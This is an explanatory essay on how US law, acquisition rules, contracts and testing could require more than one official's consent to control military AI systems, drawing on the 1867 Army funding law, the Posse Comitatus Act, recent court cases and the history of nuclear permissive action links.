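# Writing civilian control requirements into military AI procurement and acquisition rules

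## Civilian control, single-official control and how the US military buys weapons

Military procurement means deciding what equipment an armed force needs, buying it, testing it and accepting it into service. The US rules for this range from statutes to the terms of individual contracts, and they deal mostly with price, competition, safety and performance. As armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) to propose targets, plan operations and steer uncrewed vehicles, people have begun to discuss also using these rules to ensure that no single official could take control of such systems. Most of the public record on this question is American.

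Discussions of this subject tend to conflate civilian control with single-official control. Civilian control means that the armed forces are subordinate to elected and appointed civilians. In the United States, Congress and the President share that authority. Single-official control means that one person, civilian or military, can make a system act without anyone else's cooperation. Civilian control addresses the older fear of a general who ignores the government, but it offers much less protection against a civilian leader who wants to use obedient forces to stay in office.

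Civilian control of a weapon does not rule out single-official control, in which one person can control a system without anyone else's agreement. If a fleet of armed drones immediately executes any order carrying the President's authenticated code, civilian control is complete in the ordinary sense, because no general can turn the fleet against the elected government. Yet one person can send it against anyone. A missile battery that fires only when two colonels turn their keys together, and that no civilian can stop, avoids single-official control but fails the test of civilian control. A less obvious case is a systems administrator who has no authority to command troops but whose password is enough to install new software across the drone fleet. The administrator would hold single-official control because a software update is a control path, meaning any action that can change what a system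 does.

The drone fleet also fails on civilian control if it obeys a President's flagrantly illegal orders, because Congress shares power over the military and the fleet is then no longer under Congress's control. But dangerous orders often come with a legal argument, and if the fleet acts without waiting for a second person, nobody has a chance to dispute that argument before the order takes effect.

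### Congress, the President and the chain of command

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make the rules that govern both. Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time, so keeping one requires regular votes. Article II makes the President commander in chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the present arrangements partly to a tension between civilian control and uniformed leaders' freedom to operate.

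Within the executive branch, the chain of command for military operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, a civilian, and then to the four-star officers who lead the combatant commands, such as Central Command. Forces outside those commands answer to the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who answer to the Secretary of Defense. Congress wrote the operational chain into section 162 of Title 10 of the US Code, but only as a default. In the text on GovInfo, the provision begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President".

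After the Second World War, President Truman and others wanted the services to work together more closely, but there was concern that a merged military might grow too strong for civilians to control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a group of senior officers who advise the President but do not command forces. Their chairman may pass on the Secretary of Defense's orders but has no command authority. Some observers blamed the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the Marines' deployment to Beirut in 1983 on confusion over who was in charge, and in 1986 Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act to clarify the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service counts a single, clear line of command among the keys to successful operations, but it also makes it easier for any order from the top, including a bad one, to reach the forces without interference.

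Congress has also exercised control by creating Special Operations Command and Cyber Command by law and, at times, by limiting spending on withdrawals that would take troops or equipment below a set level. Its control has gaps, though. The Congressional Research Service could find no public way for Congress to directly track spending by combatant command, since the money passes through the services. In September 2026, acting secretaries whom the Senate had not confirmed for those posts were running both the Army and the Navy.

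### Many hands and the duty to refuse

A President can decide on a military operation alone but has always needed other people to do the planning, fuelling, flying and shooting. Each of them has some chance to ask questions, stall, consult a lawyer or refuse. This need for cooperation has been a check on the misuse of force at home, although nobody designed it as a procurement requirement.

Ghiotto (2025) examined how well the check would hold in a case that Justice Sonia Sotomayor had raised, in which a President orders the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to kill a political rival. Ghiotto argues that the military should disobey, just as it should disobey an order to seize the structures of government to keep the President in power. But soldiers can disobey only if they recognise the order as unlawful, and Ghiotto's thesis is that they lack the tools to do so. A President would make the order look lawful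 by claiming that his own constitutional authority covered it or that Congress had delegated the power to him.

Some federal statutes set clear limits. It is a crime for an officer or official to send troops to a polling place, except to repel armed enemies, so a soldier who receives that order can judge fairly easily whether it is legal. The Insurrection Act is much harder for a soldier to apply, because it lets the President use the armed forces against unlawful obstruction or rebellion as he "considers necessary".

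The duty to refuse is also narrower than people often suppose. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), requires members of the armed forces to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. They need not screen orders for doubtful points of law, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they know otherwise. That passage concerns the law of war, which an order to surround a legislature might not violate. Army doctrine is broader and imposes a duty to disobey any unlawful or immoral order.

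Criminal penalties, however, encourage soldiers to obey. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for the armed forces, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command can carry the death penalty in wartime. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that the code neither defines an unlawful order nor makes it a crime to fail to disobey one. A soldier tried for carrying out an order can plead obedience, unless the soldier knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley over the My Lai killings in Vietnam. The military appeals court rejected his plea of obedience because the order he claimed to have followed was "palpably illegal", as War on the Rocks recounts, but few orders are as clearly unlawful as one to kill defenceless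 civilians.

So a soldier who refuses a lawful order faces a court-martial, while one who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless the order was glaringly illegal. Experts in 6abc's *Can military members refuse orders?* said that the law presumes an order is legal, and that whoever disobeys risks a military judge later agreeing with the superior. Soldiers who agree among themselves to refuse, intending to override lawful military authority, face a charge of mutiny, which can carry the death penalty even in peacetime. The most senior officers have less to fear from criminal law. An article in Lawfare describes the limited ways military justice can reach a senior officer who defies a direct lawful order from the President or the Secretary of Defense, though either of them can remove the officer from the post.

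It is harder to say whether people would in fact refuse. Maurer, who advised commanders on the legality of orders, lists three likely influences on a soldier's judgement: the rank of the person giving the order, how routine the task is, and how far the soldier trusts the superior. He bases the list on experience and notes that nobody has studied the question directly. On his account, an order from a President starts with the strongest presumption in its favour, though its strangeness might still make soldiers hesitate. A survey of more than 700 paratroopers in the late 1970s is somewhat reassuring. The respondents most committed to the military as an institution were the most likely to accept legal but immoral orders, yet they did not accept orders to take part in war crimes. However, they were answering a questionnaire rather than responding to real orders, and the questions made the illegality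 clear.

Recent events are less comforting. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying they would be "roadblocks". Later that year US forces carried out at least 35 strikes on boats that the government accused of carrying drugs. According to Maurer, most expert commentators judged the strikes illegal, and senior military lawyers had objected. The head of Southern Command had voiced reservations and retired early, but the strikes continued. In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video urging troops to refuse illegal orders. Hegseth called statements by one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, "seditious" and opened a review that could have reduced Kelly's retired rank and pay. A federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). The appeals judges who heard the case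 that May seemed inclined to agree, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

The chance that troops will refuse an order therefore seems to be a strong check when the order is novel, plainly criminal and needs many people's cooperation, but a weak one when the order resembles routine work and comes with a legal opinion. Even a weak check has some deterrent effect, because a leader who plans to misuse troops cannot know in advance who will refuse. Software that takes over those troops' work also removes their opportunities to refuse, unless the buyer asks for another check in their place.

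### The acquisition ladder

The buyer can set requirements at seven levels. A rule against commandeering a system, which means using or abusing one's own position to direct it to an unlawful or unauthorised end, could be set at any of them, and its strength would depend heavily on the level. Several terms recur in this section. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the standard rulebook for government contracts, and the DFARS is its defence supplement. An other transaction (OT) agreement is a defence agreement outside most of the FAR. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defence policy, and an appropriations rider is a condition in a funding law that forbids or limits the use of the money. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a Pentagon office that reports to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. A waiver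 is permission from a named official to skip a requirement.

| Rung | Who writes it | Who can change or waive it | How fast | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, including the NDAA and appropriations riders | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Congress; officials only where the statute provides for a waiver | Usually months, often a year or more | Congress, through money and hearings; courts, if someone has standing to sue; prosecutors, where the law creates a crime |
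| Presidential order | The President | The same President or a successor, within the limits of statute | A day | The President, through agency heads; outsiders seldom can in court |
| Pentagon directive | Senior Pentagon officials, each in an assigned field | Those officials, the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary; whoever the directive names for waivers | Months by the usual process; a day by Secretary's memo | The Secretary and the chain of command; the inspector general can investigate and report |
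| FAR or DFARS clause | The interagency FAR Council for the FAR; the Pentagon for the DFARS | The same bodies by formal rule; agencies by "class deviation" | A year or more by rule; weeks by deviation | Contracting officers; vendors, through bid protests and claims |
| Contract or OT agreement | A government contracting or agreements officer and the vendor | Both parties by agreement; the government alone for some changes and for termination, depending on the terms | Days to months | The parties to it |
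| Technical specification | The programme office, often with the vendor | The programme office, through the contracting officer | Days to months | Government staff who accept or reject the delivery |
| Test and certification | Military test agencies and programme offices; DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programmes | Officials who decide on fielding, within the limits of statute | Days to sign a waiver; months to repeat a test | The office with power to withhold approval; DOT&E, by reporting to Congress |

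Nearly every government official who can change the rules in the second row and below works for the President. This matters little for a rule about battery life but a great deal for one that restrains the President or the Secretary of Defense, because that official could rewrite the rule, or have a subordinate rewrite it, before doing what it forbids. Only a statute avoids this problem, because repealing it takes a vote of both houses of Congress. But Congress is slow, legislators may write into law a technical detail that engineers abandon two years later, and the officials who carry out the law still belong to the executive branch.

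Pentagon policy can change almost as quickly as a presidential order. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, sets most of its standing policy in formal documents called issuances. The best known in this field is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the senior officials responsible for each field approve, revise and cancel its issuances, and an acting official can do so during a vacancy. The inspector general must have a chance to comment on every draft, and department lawyers review it. These steps slow changes, but the Secretary can avoid them by setting policy in a signed memorandum.

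The FAR once seemed harder to change. Executive Order 14275, which President Trump signed in April 2025, set off a rewrite of the whole regulation. The FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains it, posted model texts on a government website before starting the formal procedure of publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Agencies had 30 days to adopt the texts as deviations from the existing rules, according to the National Law Review. The first entry in the Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* is dated 18 December 2025. Formal proposals came out only in June and September 2026, each with a 30-day comment period, and the law firm Wiley, in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), expected the last batch before the end of the year. According to OMB (2026), the White House budget office, the formal rules incorporate policies that agencies had already begun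 to apply.

The drafters meant to keep only what was required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. A clause against single-official control that no statute required would have been an obvious candidate for deletion. Mondaq notes that changes to the FAR and DFARS affect only future contracts unless the parties modify existing ones, so a new clause would not automatically cover AI already in service.

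The military buys much of its AI outside the FAR. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) compares FAR contracts with OT agreements. A FAR contract starts from a detailed requirement and is open to full competition, with limited exceptions. It takes most of its terms unchanged from the regulation, including government powers that no commercial customer has, such as ending the contract for convenience, and several agencies can audit it. An OT agreement starts from a statement of the problem to solve. Competition is required only as far as practicable, the two sides negotiate most terms, and they can revise the work often as a prototype develops. The required rules and clauses for OT agreements fill dozens of pages, compared with thousands for the FAR and thousands more for the agency supplements.

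In 2020, other transaction (OT) agreements accounted for about $16 billion of Pentagon obligations, compared with nearly $400 billion for ordinary contracts. Bowne nonetheless found OT agreements better suited to AI, because developers change a model repeatedly and many commercial firms dislike the terms of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a two-year prototype OT agreement with a $200 million ceiling. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, says press coverage suggests that many newer AI deals take the same form. Tillipman writes that the parties to an OT agreement set its guardrails and dispute procedure by negotiation, within the limits of federal law. Both OT agreements and ordinary contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so if a model reaches the military inside another company's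 product, a separate commercial agreement between the two companies may govern its use.

A requirement that appears only in the FAR could therefore fail to cover much of the AI it was written for. Bowne's comparison also suggests that Congress could cover both FAR contracts and OT agreements by naming both in a statute, since an OT agreement must also include a particular term where federal law requires it.

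Specification and testing come last, and they determine whether the rules above them have any effect on the machine. "No single official shall control the system" is too general for engineers to build to or testers to check. A specification would have to list the actions it covers, such as loading new software or issuing credentials, and set how many people must approve each. Certification is a formal finding that the system meets stated requirements and may be fielded, made by an office with the power to withhold it. That office's independence is a weak point. DOT&E can report a failure to Congress, but the President can appoint and dismiss its director, and other officials in the same department decide whether to field the weapon.

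## Army funding laws that limited who could command

Congress's oldest means of controlling an army is the constitutional ban on funding one for more than two years at a time, an idea that grew out of English experience. In *The Federalist 26*, a December 1787 newspaper essay defending the proposed Constitution, Alexander Hamilton recalled that Charles II had kept 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority. James II raised the number to 30,000 and paid them out of his civil list, the money meant for the royal household and civil government. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without its consent.

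The U.S. Constitution also required the legislature to vote on army funding, and it limited each appropriation to two years. At the Constitutional Convention, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected that two years was too long and that the clause accepted standing armies in peacetime. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that two years matched the election cycle of the House of Representatives and that Congress might not be in session in time to renew the money every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2*. Critics also noted that Parliament voted on its army annually. James Madison answered that nothing in the British constitution required Parliament to do so, whereas Congress would be bound by the two-year limit.

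Hamilton expected the deadline to keep the army under public scrutiny. Every two years, members of Congress would have to defend the army in "a formal vote in the face of their constituents". The opposition party would have good reason to attack the majority, and the state legislatures would be watching too. An army big enough to threaten liberty could grow only in stages, so a conspiracy between Congress and the President would have to survive several elections without anyone exposing it.

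Some critics thought the limit useless, because an executive who already had a large enough army could use it to take whatever supplies he needed. Hamilton asked what pretext the executive could have had for assembling such an army in peacetime. He conceded that if a war or rebellion had made the army necessary, there was "neither preventative nor cure". The two-year vote therefore guarded against building up a dangerous force, but did much less to prevent the misuse of one that already existed. Soldiers need pay and food every month, but armed drones that Congress has already bought could keep working for some time after the money ran out, and a software update could change what they do without increasing their number.

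The two-year limit also covers less than its wording suggests. In 1904 Solicitor General Henry Hoyt concluded in a three-page opinion that it did not cover money to arm or equip the Army, which left little besides pay. Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power*, an essay from April 2026, makes a good case that Hoyt was wrong. Founding-era dictionaries defined "support" broadly, and the early Congresses put cannon, clothing, horses and pay into the same short-term funding laws. But successive administrations have followed Hoyt's reading, so the limit does not apply to most of what a military procurement office buys. In 2025 Congress appropriated $156 billion in military funding for four years, which by the essay's rough estimate cut the share of military money that complies with the limit from 83% to 68%. The essay estimates that applying the limit to weapons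 would cost up to $20.3 billion a year, because contractors would charge more for the risk that a later Congress might cancel.

### The general whom the President could not remove

In March 1867 Congress named the officer through whom the President had to command the Army. President Andrew Johnson was fighting the Republican majority in Congress over how to govern the defeated South. King (1960) explained in *The Command of the Army* that Congress had lost confidence in Johnson but trusted Ulysses Grant, the General of the Army. King was a retired Army lawyer who wrote his history while helping to draft a law on the Army's organisation.

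Grant and Edwin Stanton, the Secretary of War, had already disagreed over how orders should reach the Army. Stanton had told the Army's adjutant general to hold Grant's orders until Stanton approved them, and Grant complained that this could delay them for three or four days. In January 1866 Grant asked Stanton in writing to have all orders to the Army go through the general-in-chief. Stanton gave way but, according to Grant, soon took control again.

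Congress settled the matter in Grant's favour in section 2 of *An Act making Appropriations for the Support of the Army*. All "orders and instructions relating to military operations" from the President or the Secretary of War had to go through the General of the Army or, if he was unable to act, through the next officer in rank. Orders issued any other way were "null and void". The General's headquarters had to be in Washington, and the President could not remove, suspend or relieve him, or post him elsewhere, without the Senate's prior approval unless the General requested it.

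Under the 1867 law, an officer who knowingly passed on or obeyed an order that had bypassed Grant could go to prison for between two and twenty years. This reversed the incentives that soldiers face today, when refusing an order risks a court-martial and obeying an unlawful one is often excusable. The offence was also easy to recognise, because an officer only had to check whether the order had come through Grant's office, not assess its purpose or the President's legal theory.

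Johnson could not bypass Grant or replace him with someone more willing, and Grant would have seen every operational order before the troops did. But Congress did not expressly give Grant a veto. He was still Johnson's subordinate, and the text leaves open whether he could lawfully have refused to pass an order on.

Johnson signed the bill on 2 March 1867 because refusing would have left the Army without money. In a message to the House, he protested that the section "virtually deprives the President of his constitutional functions as Commander in Chief" and had no place in a funding law. King thought a veto would have failed anyway, given the size and hostility of the Republican majority.

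A year later the provision became part of the case for removing Johnson from office. He had tried to dismiss Stanton, and on 22 February 1868 he summoned Major General William Emory, who commanded the troops around Washington, and told him the provision was unconstitutional. In the impeachment article reproduced in the National Park Service's *Article IX*, the House accused Johnson of trying to induce Emory to take orders that had not come through Grant. Emory testified that he had told Johnson officers considered themselves bound by the law, which the Army had issued as a general order, and that Johnson then dropped the subject. The Senate fell one vote short of convicting Johnson on three other articles and never voted on this one, and neither the Senate nor any court ruled on whether the provision was valid.

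Congress repealed the provision in July 1870, when Grant was President and the reason for it had gone. Grant had already chosen to send his orders for military operations through the new General of the Army, William Sherman, and later Army regulations kept the same channel. King saw no contradiction in this, arguing that a commander in chief may freely choose a channel but is "commander in chief in name only" if somebody else can impose one. He thought Johnson had been right because choosing the channel for orders, assigning officers and placing the headquarters were all functions of command.

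The Army did not endorse King's opinion. His reasoning was also broad enough that he considered two laws of the late 1940s unconstitutional because they gave the uniformed heads of the Navy and the Air Force command of their services' forces. President Eisenhower asked Congress to repeal such provisions in 1958, but he gave a practical reason, that the resulting chain of command was "cumbersome and unreliable in time of peace and not usable in time of war". Even so, the episode with Emory is about the best evidence that a rule about how orders are routed can work. Emory told his commander in chief in person that he would follow the law, and he could do so without deciding whether the President intended anything unlawful.

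### Posse Comitatus and the courts

The army funding law of June 1878 restricted what anyone could use federal troops for, but it did not place a second official between the President and the troops. Federal troops had guarded polling places and Republican state governments in the South after the Civil War, and Democrats, who now controlled the House, wanted to prevent their return. Their provision, the Posse Comitatus Act, is named after the citizens a sheriff can summon to help enforce the law. It made it a crime to use any part of the Army "for the purpose of executing the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allowed it. Congress extended the restriction to the Air Force in 1956 and to the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force in 2021.

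The 1878 section was partly an appropriations rider, because it also barred spending that year's army money on troops employed in violation of it. But its main rule, like the one on Grant's orders, was permanent law that Congress had attached to a bill the President needed. A President could still refuse such a bill, and in April 1879 Rutherford Hayes vetoed the next army funding bill because of a section on keeping the peace at elections. His message, which the Miller Center reproduces, described the 1878 provision as an effort "to remove all apprehension" of military interference. In June he signed a version that only barred spending on the use of soldiers as police at the polls. That restriction applied to only one year's money, while the criminal ban in the Posse Comitatus Act is still in force.

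The Posse Comitatus Act has broad exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* lists several statutes that authorise the use of troops, above all the Insurrection Acts, which presidents have invoked many times. The Act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. The executive branch has claimed further exceptions based on the Constitution alone. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* argues that no such exceptions exist, because no part of the Constitution expressly lets the President use soldiers to enforce the law, and that the drafters mentioned constitutional exceptions only as a face-saving compromise.

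Prosecutions under the Act have been very rare. In an abridged version of its report from 2018, the Congressional Research Service found that the Act's greatest effect comes from the armed forces' own compliance. Military lawyers teach it, and commanders avoid tasks that might violate it. This makes the Act a weaker model for machines than it first appears, because a buyer would have to ask for an equivalent of that habit of compliance in the system's design or in the procedures around it.

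Judges became much more involved in 2025, when President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles and Washington and tried to send them to Portland and Chicago. Outside Washington he relied mainly on a statute that lets a President take National Guard troops into federal service when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The administration argued that courts could not review that judgement. In June the federal appeals court for the western states held in *Newsom v. Trump* that courts could review it, but only with great deference, and let the California deployment continue. In September Judge Charles Breyer ruled that troops in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by, among other things, setting up security perimeters and traffic blockades. The appeals court put his order on hold. In October Judge Karin Immergut found the President's assessment of conditions in Portland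 "simply untethered to the facts" and blocked the deployment there.

The Supreme Court went further on 23 December 2025, when it refused in *Trump v. Illinois* to let the Chicago deployment go ahead while the case continued. The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the regular military, so the statute applied only where the military could lawfully enforce the law. The government had not identified any authority for the military to do so in Illinois. The ruling was preliminary, concerned one statute, and did not restrict the much broader Insurrection Act. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Court had treated as final a President's decision that an emergency required the militia.

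Court rulings can also come too late. Breyer ruled on the Posse Comitatus Act almost three months after the first troops arrived in Los Angeles. That is quick for a trial court and still useful against a deployment that lasts for months, but soldiers or machines could surround a legislature and take control of it before anyone had filed a complaint. This is a practical reason to require a second person's agreement before an order takes effect.

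### Can Congress require a second official's consent?

No court has decided whether Congress may make a President's military order depend on somebody else's agreement. Both sides have respectable arguments.

The argument for Congress starts from the fact that the President has no constitutional right to an army. Congress decides whether there will be one, pays for it and makes rules for its "Government and Regulation". If Congress can specify whom soldiers must obey, what they may do to prisoners and when they may enter a polling place, it is hard to see why it could not also specify what makes a lethal order valid. A two-signature requirement would apply to every order of a certain type without directing the President to fight a particular war or take a particular hill. The case is strongest for domestic operations, because Article I expressly lets Congress provide for calling out the militia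 to enforce the law and suppress insurrections.

Two Supreme Court decisions support this reading. *Little v. Barreme* (1804) arose from the undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorised the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The Secretary of the Navy, acting for President John Adams, ordered captains to stop ships sailing to or from those ports, and Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish* on its way from one. Chief Justice John Marshall held Little personally liable for damages. Marshall thought the President might have had the power to order such captures if Congress had been silent. But Congress had prescribed how ships were to be seized, and the President's instructions could not make other seizures lawful.

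In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Truman had wanted to prevent a strike that, he said, would endanger the troops in Korea. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. Jackson sorted cases into three categories:

- When the President acts with Congress's authorisation, his power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can delegate.
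- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President has only his own powers, and the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When the President acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

An order that ignored a statutory requirement for a second signature would fall into the last category. Jackson also wrote that Congress's power to regulate the forces might "to some unknown extent, impinge upon even command functions". That is probably the most helpful sentence in the case law for supporters of two-person control, though Jackson deliberately left the extent of that power open.

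The opposing argument is that "Commander in Chief" must mean at least that nobody else in the armed forces or the executive branch can overrule the President on a lawful order. Hamilton, who had defended Congress's control of the money, wrote in *The Federalist 74* that the direction of war calls for "the exercise of power by a single hand". King points out that the framers' models were kings and colonial governors who sometimes led their troops in person. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase, in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan*, allowed Congress all the legislation needed for war except what "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A law that let a general or a cabinet secretary block an order would interfere with command, and it would let an official less answerable to voters overrule the President.

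The worry about efficiency has some historical support. In July 1864 Confederate cavalry entered the District of Columbia while authority over the Union forces was split among Grant in Virginia, his chief of staff in Washington, and Lincoln. King quotes a dispatch from Assistant Secretary of War Charles Dana complaining that the chief of staff would give no orders except those he received and that the President would give none. Grant had to decide from a distance. A rule that requires agreement between officials who can't reach one another could have the same result.

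The precedents do not really settle the disagreement, because neither involved an order to troops on a battlefield. Little's case concerned captures at sea, which the Constitution expressly assigns to Congress, and Truman's concerned factories in Pennsylvania and Ohio. The presidential argument is too broad if it rules out every procedure for validating an order, since military law has many such procedures. Congress's argument is weaker when a co-signer could stop the President from responding to an attack, and stronger when the order would send forces against people inside the United States.

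Congress has a stronger argument for requiring a co-signer when an order would send forces against people inside the United States than when the co-signer could stop the President from responding to an attack.

Presidents can also contest such a law without going to court by issuing a signing statement, which explains how they will interpret a bill they are approving. Johnson's protest was an early example. When George W. Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, he wrote that he would apply it consistently with his powers as Commander in Chief, which left it unclear whether he would follow the ban in every case. A signing statement does not change the law, but officers and Pentagon lawyers read it as a sign of what their superiors will expect. Courts may never resolve the disagreement, because it is often hard to find anyone with standing to sue.

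### Co-signers whom the President can dismiss

Even a valid requirement for a second signature would achieve little if the President could replace the signer with someone compliant the same afternoon. Johnson made a similar point on the day he signed the army funding bill, when he vetoed another bill that put ten Southern states under military commanders. His purpose was to protect white rule there, but his reasoning about checks was sound. Requiring a military commission's approval would be "scarcely the slightest check" on a commander who could appoint the commission from his own subordinates and revise its decisions.

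In 1867 Congress protected the people it trusted from dismissal. Besides shielding Grant, it passed the Tenure of Office Act, which required the President to get the Senate's agreement before removing many civilian officials. Under that law Stanton returned to the War Department in January 1868 against Johnson's wishes and stayed until May. King thought the resulting hostility prevented strong, unified command of the Army. He also considered the law unconstitutional, citing *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court struck down a similar restriction on removing postmasters.

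The Court made this remedy much harder to use on 29 June 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held, six to three, that this restriction violated the separation of powers, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials remain accountable to the President, "and the President to the people", only if he can remove them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

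The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that the ruling will reach other commissions that bring lawsuits, issue binding rules or decide claims. Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An official who approves armed operations would be much harder to fit into that exception than a central banker. The Court did not rule on military officers. Current law restricts dismissing them from the service in peacetime, but the President can still move them out of a post, including one that carries co-signing authority.

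A co-signer from outside the executive branch would raise other problems. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court barred Congress from giving executive duties to an official it can remove, so a legislative co-signer is constitutionally doubtful. Judges have approved secret surveillance for foreign intelligence since 1978, but having them approve military operations would go much further and might be slow.

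The remaining option is to make dismissal politically damaging. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. His Attorney General and Deputy Attorney General both refused and left office before a third official carried out the dismissal. The refusals produced a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. A removable co-signer can still cause delay and draw attention, especially if several people must agree and Congress learns at once when one of them is removed. Notice requirements alone are weak protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

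### Limits on buying and limits on commanding

The constitutional objection is weaker when Congress regulates the equipment rather than the President's orders. Congress can refuse to buy a drone fleet, buy half of one, or require a shorter range, and the Commander in Chief clause does not entitle the President to aircraft that Congress declined to buy. Justice Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command". By the same logic, Congress could refuse to pay for any armed system that accepts an order or a software update on one person's credentials.

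A President's lawyers would reply that such a condition is equivalent to the 1867 provision, because a machine that needs two approvals constrains its commander as much as a law that requires them. They could cite *United States v. Lovett* (1946), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on paying the salaries of three named officials. The Court treated the ban as an unconstitutional punishment even though it was part of an appropriations law.

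Much would then depend on who held the second credential. If the law required two authorised people and let the President choose them from the chain of command, he would keep control of the fleet, and the condition would look like a safety feature. If the law named a particular general and forbade the President to replace him, it would put that general in Grant's position and be open to the objection Johnson made. The first design is much easier to defend in court, but it offers less protection against a President who chooses both people for their loyalty.

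## How nuclear weapons came to need more than one person

The US military's longest experience buying weapons that no single operator can fire is with nuclear arms. It began with doubts about who really controlled American nuclear weapons in Europe.

By 1960 the United States had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces, including bombs for allied aircraft that stood ready to take off at short notice. The Atomic Energy Act restricted the transfer of weapons to other countries, so Americans kept formal custody of them. In November and December 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, visited 15 installations in eight countries between Britain and Turkey. Two years later the committee's chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, told a closed session that they had found "just a token custody on our part" and that, for practical purposes,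 friendly nations had the weapons (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

Holifield's group worried about spies and saboteurs, especially where the host government was unstable. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested putting an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. Holifield recalled that the device was meant to guard against seizure of the weapons or "a Colonel's Revolt". People now have a similar fear that officials might commandeer AI.

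### Kennedy's order of June 1962

President Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
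- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- making the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly achieved the first aim. He thought the last could not be achieved until engineers could build weapons that destroyed themselves when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

He offered Kennedy five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, would have covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million. It covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

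Kennedy's order went further than the committee had wanted. Agnew's device was for weapons that foreigners might seize, but the order changed the purpose of the lock by also covering weapons in the hands of Americans. Holifield saw no reason to lock weapons on American ships, where a lock could only cause delay. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised a serious objection, warning that a hurried device could in effect disarm the United States. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons they could not use.

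### How the lock works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held elsewhere. The first models for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles were electro-mechanical and needed a preset number. As a stopgap, some bombs got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, the plan was to keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

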